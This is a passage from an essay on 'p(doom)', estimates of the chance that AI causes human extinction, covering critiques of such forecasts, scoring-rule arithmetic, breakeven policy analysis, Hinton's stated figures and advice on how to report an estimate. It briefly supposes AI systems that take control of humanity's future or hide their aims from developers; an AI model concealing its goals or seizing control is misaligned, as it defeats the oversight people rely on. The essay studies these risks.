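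Suppose two experts both say 5%. One says she has good evidence that developers can detect and correct dangerous systems. The other says he has little evidence either way, and chose 5% because most frightening predictions turn out to be wrong. An official could ask other researchers to check the first expert's evidence, and could pay for tests that might give the second expert some. Asking what evidence lies behind an estimate would also help to explain the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That figure might come from specific evidence that people will keep AI under control, or from a general reluctance to predict extinction. New evidence about how AI systems behave would be directly relevant to the first reason, but might hardly affect the second.

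## Are the estimates too unreliable to guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is very little evidence behind any p(doom) in the policy debate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on these numbers, which they consider too poorly supported to justify laws. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they largely agree with Alexander's defence of them. They also don't mind if academics or companies forecast extinction for their own purposes.

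### What a forecaster could tell a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: past cases, theory and personal judgement.

Past cases work well for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison. For AI, forecasters have used comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) or to lose control of it.

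Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI. Some have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even if they are right, they still wouldn't know whether people could control such a system.

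That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

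A forecaster can still ask people to trust a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we wouldn't believe someone who is excellent at predicting elections if they announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify burdens those companies and their users, so it owes them an explanation. They think a forecaster's 10% estimate doesn't provide one, because a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people based on a contested belief that those people could reasonably reject.

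People can reasonably doubt a forecast that turns out to be right, so this argument doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong. But it also applies to the companies, because if a company's work might kill everyone, people could reasonably reject its assurance that the risk is small. Whether the government restricts the company or leaves it alone, some people will have to live with the consequences of a guess they disagree with.

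Even a well-supported number might not help officials who don't know how to interpret it. While chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose number was about a thousand times lower. They think experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and officials who hear those numbers come away with vague fears of their own.

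When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They added that they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead, and that forecasting in general is valuable. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

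Narayanan and Kapoor support their point about track records with a calculation. Tournaments often grade forecasts with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and someone who says 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.

Suppose two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The exact forecaster always states the true probability. The cautious forecaster does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the two would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the exact forecaster had a 95% chance of the better average score. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, they would need on the order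 of a trillion.

Let ε be the cautious forecaster's minimum, here 0.01. The two forecasters disagree only when the true probability is below ε, which happens on one question in a hundred. On those questions, the exact forecaster's expected lead is about ε/4. Averaged over all questions, the lead is ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck matters far more than this, because the score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the two people answer different questions, one of them may simply have more luck. The number of forecasts needed to average out that luck grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, which is where the hundred million comes from. (If you include the constants, it is about two billion.)

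But tournaments can give everyone the same questions. The exact and the cautious forecaster would then give identical answers, and get identical scores, on 99 questions out of 100. Only luck on the remaining question can affect who wins. The variance of the gap between their scores is now about ε²/4, which happens to equal the average gap. The number of questions needed is therefore about

2.7 × variance / (average gap)² = 2.7 × 4/ε² = 108,000

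where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. The true figure is somewhat higher, because so few of the rare events happen that their effect doesn't follow a bell curve. The Brier score needs roughly as many questions as the logarithmic score.

Only about one in a hundred of those questions concerns an event with a probability below 1%, so a tournament made up entirely of such events would need little more than a thousand questions. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the events happened, so if none does, we have good evidence that the forecaster is exaggerating. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that this kind of error is "empirically undetectable"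 is therefore too strong.

Exaggeration is still very hard to detect in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored only 38 questions from its tournament so far, and there aren't hundreds of independent events resembling human extinction to test forecasts against. Showing that someone exaggerates the risk of bank failures or volcanic eruptions wouldn't prove that they exaggerate the risk from AI.

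Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often go into AI research believing that AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They also say that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens. This last argument is mistaken, because the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probability. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the mean, 0.505%, and Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote to their essay that the rule rewards the mean.

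They don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. In their view, people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof, so only errors that support restrictions need scrutiny. That may be a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a law, but we can't use it to determine whether the estimates are too high.

### "We don't know" and "it will be fine"

Several readers of the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, a claim they promised to defend in a later essay. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The effect of a restriction on the chance of extinction has no reference class either, and no accepted theory predicts it.

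The economist Tyler Cowen goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that when printing and fossil fuels began, nobody had much idea what they would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that arguing about the future makes people too pessimistic. It's much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated new society would hold together, so the longer people talk, the more likely destruction seems.

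Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. To show the flaw, he imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander tries three ways of repairing Cowen's argument. The first starts from the low rate at which new things wipe out humanity, but another reference class, such as more intelligent human species replacing their predecessors, gives a rate near 100%. The second treats extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and so gives it a probability of 1%. By that method, the estimated risk from the starship would fall each time someone thought of another thing the aliens might want, such as uranium or religious converts. Third, Cowen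 might think that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

At the time, Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. His objection to Cowen doesn't depend on that number, because someone who thinks the risk is 1% can also see that the starship isn't safe just because we know nothing about it.

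However, Cowen has another argument that Alexander hardly addresses. Cowen thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so the choice is between an upheaval with AI and an upheaval without it. He argues that AI could bring immense benefits and help people deal with other existential risks, and that if America holds back, China may build it instead. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" while continuing to work on alignment, and he has funded some of that work.

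This is a better argument, but it requires the kind of estimate that Cowen says nobody can make. Suppose a world without advanced AI has a 3% risk of existential catastrophe, and AI would remove two percentage points of it by helping to prevent pandemics and wars. Building AI then makes humanity safer only if AI itself adds less than two points. Anyone who recommends building it for safety must think the added risk is probably below that, and anyone who recommends it for its other benefits must still think the risk is low enough to be worth taking. Cowen does forecast that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

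Cowen later argued, in an interview he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), that people who fear extinction need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the burden of proof. His argument is about what governments may do when the risk is unknown, and it doesn't depend on the risk being distant.

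### When the worst case should decide

Regulators often have to act without good probabilities, and Sunstein sometimes recommends breakeven analysis in such cases. Suppose a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, but nobody can say where. Regulators should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. If the lowest benefit were $50 million, the method wouldn't settle whether to adopt it.

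For harder cases, Sunstein considers the maxmin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He takes three conditions for using it from the philosopher John Rawls: people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and find the worst outcome unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, added that the threat must be realistic. He illustrated the rule with two options. One gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea of the odds, you would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

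A ban on advanced AI meets some of these conditions but not the one about gains. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits for health, safety and wealth. He also warns that a society following the rule could spend everything on preventing one of 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and have nothing left for serious harms that it knew to be 90% likely. People also misjudge which technologies are dangerous. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the rule, and Elster thought the same of nuclear power, but Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

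He still thinks worst-case reasoning makes sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require giving up too much. Whether it makes sense can therefore depend on the AI policy. A permanent ban would give up all of the gains, while a requirement that delayed each new model by a month for testing would give up very little. Someone could accept worst-case reasoning for the testing requirement and reject it for the ban without changing their mind about the danger of AI.

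According to Sunstein, decision theory can't settle the hardest cases, and people have to use their judgement. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, if a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait for more information. He accepts that this could mean taking too many precautions.

### Forecasts that were too slow

We can at least check how well forecasters have predicted AI's progress. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first questions to be resolved from its 2022 tournament. Four were about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests. The table gives the average probabilities that each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

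| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. But both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

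The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts of AI have had similar problems. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The forecast was clearly too low, but solving a few more problems is weaker evidence of general progress in AI than the percentages suggest.

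The next example doesn't have this weakness. In spring 2026, panellists forecast the length of software tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and if so, expected this in 2050.

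The panel's estimates of catastrophe remain low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts this with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, an estimate it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The disagreement is larger than the difference between these figures, because the experts' definition of catastrophe requires the deaths of only a tenth of humanity.

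### Why milestones say little about extinction

People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction by a similar amount. For example, the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument already thought it 80% likely that the powerful systems he described would be possible and affordable by 2070, and put the overall risk of catastrophe at 1%. Raising the 80% to 100%, and changing nothing else, would have increased their estimate of the overall risk only to 1.25%.

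Their estimate was low mainly because they doubted that the systems would disempower humanity, and a gold medal in mathematics is poor evidence about that. The medal could be indirect evidence, since faster progress leaves less time to work on safety, and people who are repeatedly surprised by AI's abilities might also be surprised by what it does with them. But nobody knows how much to raise an estimate for these reasons.

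Individual track records don't help either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. More questions will have answers in 2030, and those answers may show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views about extinction, but they won't show whose views are right.

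Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should use forecasts of milestones, but they warn that forecasting questions often measure the wrong thing. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which the question defined as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought that exam results didn't even show whether AI could replace workers.

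One possible way round the problem is to forecast real harms of increasing size. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. We can observe the smaller disasters, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the larger ones, as we do from small asteroids about large ones. This works only if large AI disasters have the same causes as small ones. We might learn very little from a hundred thousand cases of fraud by AI about whether an AI system would try to take power.

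The AI systems in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) give less than a 0.5% chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. They also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Such conditional forecasts are closer to what a government needs. But Alexander (2026) warns in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that although AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, researchers don't yet know how far that success extends to conditional ones.

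### Policies that make sense at many estimates

A policy's value depends on how much it lowers the risk, which we can't work out from p(doom) alone. Halving a 1% risk removes half a percentage point, while a policy that barely affects a 20% risk might remove a hundredth of a point. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that, for AI, it's hard even to define what the risk would be without a policy. Climate scientists can imagine a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable even without a policy, because customers want products that follow instructions.

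If we could estimate a policy's effect, we could use breakeven analysis to find out how high the risk must be for the policy to be worthwhile:

breakeven risk = cost / (share of the risk removed × value of avoiding a catastrophe)

Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year's world output. It could require companies to report dangerous incidents, which would cost $1 billion and remove 1% of the risk. Or it could join a long international halt to developing the most advanced AI, which would cost $5 trillion and remove half the risk. Reporting is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%, and the halt is worth its cost if the risk is above 10%. The table gives each policy's net benefit at four estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's projects.

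| Estimated risk | Reporting | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics in the adversarial collaboration) | +$0.2 billion | −$4.9 trillion |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster in the tournament) | +$2.8 billion | −$4.8 trillion |
| 3% (median AI expert in the tournament) | +$29 billion | −$3.5 trillion |
| 20% (concerned group in the adversarial collaboration) | +$199 billion | +$5 trillion |

People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 could all support mandatory reporting without settling whose estimate is right. But they would have to agree roughly on how much of the risk reporting removes. If it removed only 0.1%, the breakeven risk would be 1%, and the sceptics and superforecasters would need another reason to support it.

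Narayanan and Kapoor apply a stricter test, recommending policies that would do more good than harm even if the existential risk is negligible. They say such policies exist, but their essay doesn't list them. Incident reports could pass the test by helping to prevent ordinary harms, and so could better protection against cyberattacks by AI systems. Harford thinks one such attack, on the AI company Hugging Face, may explain the recent attention to p(doom).

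Ordinary harms can be very large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), they thought 18 of these risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. These are still expert guesses, but they concern events that we can observe within a few years, and a government could act on them without any view about extinction.

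Such policies may not be enough. In the table, someone who thinks the risk is 20% should support reporting, but reporting would only lower the risk to 19.8%. If they rejected the halt, they would give up $5 trillion in expected benefits. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly asked whether governments shouldn't also check that their policies would help if the risk is high.

The answer also depends on what is at stake. A person who values humanity's future at $10 quadrillion, a hundred times the figure in the example, would support the halt at any risk above 0.1%. This may be why a reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since either would justify trying to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this reasoning because large enough stakes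 can justify almost any policy at almost any probability. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

Many people who study AI want more than reporting. The 272 experts also estimated how likely the catastrophes would be if governments and companies adopted cost-effective precautions. IDM reports that every estimated risk fell, but five remained above 10%, a level that counts as "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

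## How should a provisional number be stated and read?

Journalists, officials and colleagues keep asking researchers for a p(doom), but the same answer can mean different things from different people. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo traces many misunderstandings about AI to a difference in how people report their estimates. People following inside-view norms report what their own model of the future implies without allowing for its flaws, while those following Knightian norms first adjust the number for those flaws.

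### A conversation about 90%

Ngo imagines a pessimist telling a sceptic that an existential catastrophe from AI is 90% likely. The sceptic asks how anyone can be so sure about something unprecedented. The pessimist replies that they have thought about it a lot and see hardly any ways for humanity to survive. The sceptic says that nobody can forecast those ways well enough to be that confident, and both get frustrated.

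They never discuss AI, though the pessimist wanted to explain the danger and the sceptic wanted to listen. The sceptic assumed that the 90% already allowed for model error, thought that a proper allowance would be more than 10%, and concluded that the pessimist was overconfident. But the pessimist may have made no allowance at all. In that case, the 30% chance of model error and the 5% fallback used earlier would give an all-things-considered estimate of 64.5%. Ngo says this problem kept coming up in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares.

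Ngo advises people to make claims about their model where they can, such as that they see few ways to survive. A sceptic can question that claim without first settling how predictable the future is, whereas "We're all going to die" invites an argument about whether anybody could know that. Adding "probably" helps, because the sentence then stays true under a larger or smaller allowance for unpredictability. Anyone who gives a number should say whether it includes this allowance. Ngo admits that following this advice makes claims somewhat less rhetorically forceful.

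He also thinks that the size of the allowance seldom affects what people should do, because the best plan is usually the one their model supports. That seems too optimistic for policies that require large sacrifices. The long halt in the earlier example is worthwhile if the estimate is 64.5%, but not if a larger allowance brings it below 10%. A commenter doubted that better wording would help with someone like Cowen, who rejects Yudkowsky's way of reasoning about AI as well as his number. Ngo agreed that such disagreements are real, but wasn't sure how much they would matter once people discussed the details.

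Another commenter worried that the allowance could be arbitrary, because critics can attack each step of a twelve-step argument for AI risk but have nothing to attack when someone simply feels that the future is unpredictable. The commenter would accept an allowance from a person who explained why this subject is unpredictable, but not from one who made confident forecasts about equally unpredictable subjects. Ngo proposes judging a model by the thought behind it and its successful predictions. This gives listeners something to check, but they still wouldn't know how many percentage points to take off.

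Speakers could instead name the conditions under which their model would fail. One commenter's example is a person who is 90% confident that everyone would die if OpenAI built an AGI that could coordinate AI research a tenth as efficiently as humans do. This person adds that the forecast assumes OpenAI will keep treating risks as it does now, running many copies of the system will be cheap, and AI can improve itself a great deal. A sceptic can then ask about whichever assumption seems weakest.

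A reader objected that the worst surprises are the ones nobody would list. For example, "self-improvement" might be the wrong way to think about AI. The commenter replied that the model's owner would notice, because events would stop matching some part of the model. But noticing in 2030 doesn't help with a decision in 2026, so people need some estimate of how likely the model is to fail as well as a list of conditions to watch for.

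### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton has given an estimate of each kind, and has also refused to give one. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, when an interviewer asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed, said it was somewhere between 0% and 100%, and added only that it was "not inconceivable".

In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said on video that he thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, a remark that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes in its collection of experts' statements. He explained that he doesn't usually say this because other people think the risk is lower. Taking account of the opinions of everybody he knows, he arrived at something like 10% to 20%. The figure newspapers usually attach to his name may therefore be less than half of what he would say if he trusted only his own judgement.

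If his own estimate was 60% and the people he knows averaged 5%, a combined figure of 15% means he gave his own view a weight of about 18%. If they averaged 10%, he gave it a weight of 10%.

Deferring to others makes sense for someone who has to decide what to do, but it skews the average when somebody else combines the estimates. A forum author who dislikes p(doom) illustrates this with people guessing the number of beans in a jar. One person writes 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees the first guess and writes 3,000 instead. Their independent guesses would have averaged 3,000, but their written guesses average 2,000, which gives the first person three quarters of the weight. A survey that averages Hinton's 10–20% with the opinions of the people he deferred to makes the same mistake. It should instead ask for his independent estimate, which is above 50%.

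His public figure has changed little since. In September 2026 a BBC presenter asked him about a claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he said nobody knows how to estimate this, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* In July 2025 he had accepted roughly 20% within two decades. If the risk were the same in each decade, that would be about 10.6% for each, so the two answers are consistent. However, both times he was responding to a number an interviewer had put to him.

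Later that autumn, Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reported that Hinton gave humanity an 80–90% chance of survival, which is equivalent to the same 10–20% risk. It's less clear what he assumes people will do. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* quotes him as saying that his figure shows the danger is serious, and also that we'll probably be fine if we do the right thing. If the 80–90% applies only when people do the right thing, his overall estimate of the risk must be higher than 10–20%, unless he is sure that they will.

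Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked the 10% figure, saying "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). Huang is right that the 10% didn't come from research, but neither did his own view that there's virtually no chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2030.

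### Refusing to give a number

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes Nanda's 2025 explanation that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and thought the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

The same post reproduces a broader complaint from Yudkowsky. He says he spent two decades telling people not to go to parties and swap made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, only for them to start swapping p(doom) instead. He would want to know the probability of doom given a particular course of action. He points out that two people with the same number may have very different models, as Carlsmith's two reviewers did when both said 2%. Most people also lack the calibration training needed to give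 a meaningful answer, and he thinks forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. Above all, he thinks people treat the number like a star sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts behind it.

He suggests asking for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction". One reader answered with a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. We learn far more about how the reader expects AI to develop from that answer than we would from "80%".

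Other readers found this question just as vague. It doesn't specify whether the policy is for the United Nations, American regulators or the people running the leading AI companies, or whether preventing extinction means reducing the risk to, say, 10% or 1%. One reader compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Another reader constantly uses estimates of the risk of AI takeover in different situations, such as when a responsible company has a three-year lead over its rivals, to decide what to work on. These estimates are still probabilities, but they are conditional, as Yudkowsky wanted.

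The forum author with the jar of beans called p(doom) a dumb meme, partly because it treats the future as something that just happens to us. If you tell your wife there's an 8% chance you'll divorce within five years, she may wonder how committed you are and reply with 14%, and the conversation could endanger the marriage. When the leader of an AI company predicts that its rivals won't slow down, those rivals may conclude that the company won't either. Some people say their p(doom) is low because they expect humanity to see the danger and stop in time, and a listener could take this to mean that nobody needs to stop.

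Several commenters replied that most people can hardly affect the outcome, so their estimate would be nearly the same whatever they did. This is a good answer for an ordinary forecaster but a weaker one for the head of a government or a large AI company.

The author would rather ask people how their views have changed. A pessimist might start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, then learn of a promising alignment technique and lower his odds to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, but he considers the technique strong enough to divide the odds by 11. Someone who started at 50% and agreed with him about the technique would now be at about 8%.

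Shapira, on whose show the author had appeared, defended asking guests for their p(doom). More than a third of them either dispute the question or give an answer such as 0.1%. He would agree that p(doom) was a dumb meme if most people's estimates lay between 10% and 90%, because arguing over 30% or 70% would then be a waste of time. In one of his debates, the physicist Max Tegmark said more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball less than 0.1%, and Shapira thinks this difference explains most of their disagreement about policy. He accepts that p(doom) may provide only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question, but he wants to get that information first.

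For a decision about the long halt, the difference between 0.1% and 30% matters a great deal, but the difference between 30% and 70% does not. The danger is that people use someone's answer to decide whether they deserve a hearing. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question as a quick way to find disagreements, but it also treats an answer below 1% from someone building advanced AI as a sign that they probably don't know the arguments or are "maybe dumb in some ways". The median superforecaster's estimate was also below 1%, at 0.38%, after months in a tournament on the subject.

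### How precise to be

In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the value of precise probabilities by rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the broad categories that people express with phrases such as "likely" or "very unlikely". Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. The loss didn't depend on forecasts close to 0% or 100%, or on questions about the very near future.

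This seems to conflict with Christiano's advice to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures". But noisy numbers can still contain information, and rounding them doesn't remove the noise. Suppose a researcher's answers vary around a stable credence of 50% with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. The average squared error of a single answer relative to that credence is then about 0.018. Rounding each answer to the nearest 10% adds only about 0.0008. Sorting the answers into three equal categories adds about 0.009, increasing the error by about half.

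Rounding to half a significant figure would be worse, because the next step above 30% is 100%, so Christiano's 66% would round up to certain doom. His phrase "half a significant figure" is better read as a warning about how much his answers vary than as a rounding rule. He published figures such as 22% and 46%, and readers can use those digits to see how the parts of his estimate add up.

Rounding small probabilities to the nearest 10% would turn both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the sceptics' 0.12% into zero and hide the difference between a small risk and no risk. One significant figure is usually enough for numbers this small. Friedman and colleagues' result comes from questions with known answers, so it can't show that the second digit of anyone's p(doom) is informative.

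People might avoid giving a range because they fear that nobody will trust them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave people figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of their uncertainty. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words instead of numbers. That's encouraging, but a range for last year's migration is much narrower than 10–90% for human extinction, and the wider range may reduce trust more.

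The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" means 33–66%, the same range as Christiano's answers on different days. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree, so it covers some of what Lohn wanted officials to ask about. A panel on AI could say that a catastrophe was about as likely as not but that it had very low confidence in this judgement.

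The climate panel would probably not say that, however, because it generally reserves its likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence. Readers can also misunderstand the terms. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that many readers took "very likely", which the panel defines as at least 90%, to mean something much weaker, even when they had the definitions. Readers understood the terms better when the numbers were printed next to them.

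### Rewriting "my p(doom) is 50%"

*Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends specifying exactly which events you mean when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else. It gives the example of the podcaster Lex Fridman, who apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us. Suppose Clara, a researcher, wants to replace "my p(doom) is 50%" with a statement that others can use.

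| Part | What Clara could say | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of humanity's future." | Her estimate for extinction alone could be much lower. |
| Horizon | "Before 2100, given the safety work and regulation I expect." | This is a forecast of what will happen, not of what would happen if nobody acted. |
| Date | "1 October 2026." | She may have learned something since. |
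| Kind of estimate | "50% all things considered. My own model gives 70%. I think it's 60% likely to be right, and I'd say 20% if it's wrong." | Use the 50% for what she would act on, and the 70% when combining her model with other people's. |
| Daily spread | "On most days I'd say between 35% and 65%. The 50% is an average of nine answers over three months." | A single answer of 60% wouldn't show that she had changed her mind. |
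| Resilience | "Another week's thought would probably move it by less than 5 points. Two years of events could easily move it by 20." | She expects to learn more from events than from further argument. |
| Time spent | "About 200 hours." | The estimate is more than a first reaction, but it isn't necessarily accurate. |
| What would change it | "There's a 25% chance that by the end of 2028 developers will be able to reliably detect a model that hides its aims. I'd then say 20%, and otherwise 60%." | Research on detecting deception matters a great deal to her. |

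Readers can check some of this for consistency. Her model and her fallback together give 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. Her two possible estimates at the end of 2028 also average 50% (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60%), as the martingale property requires.

The daily spread helps readers interpret her next estimate. If her answers are as noisy as in the earlier example, an average over nine independent days has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. A rise in the average from 50% to 60% could easily be noise. A rise to 65% would be hard to explain as noise, and readers could reasonably ask her what had happened.

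They can also hold her to her plan. If 2028 ends without a reliable way to detect hidden aims and she still says 50%, then either something else has reassured her or she never believed that detection mattered so much. Knowing which is true would not tell them whether 50% was right, but it would help them decide how much to rely on her.

Few interviewers would let her recite the whole table. In one sentence, she could say, "I think it's about fifty-fifty that AI kills us all or takes over for good by 2100, though on another day I might say 35% or 65%."
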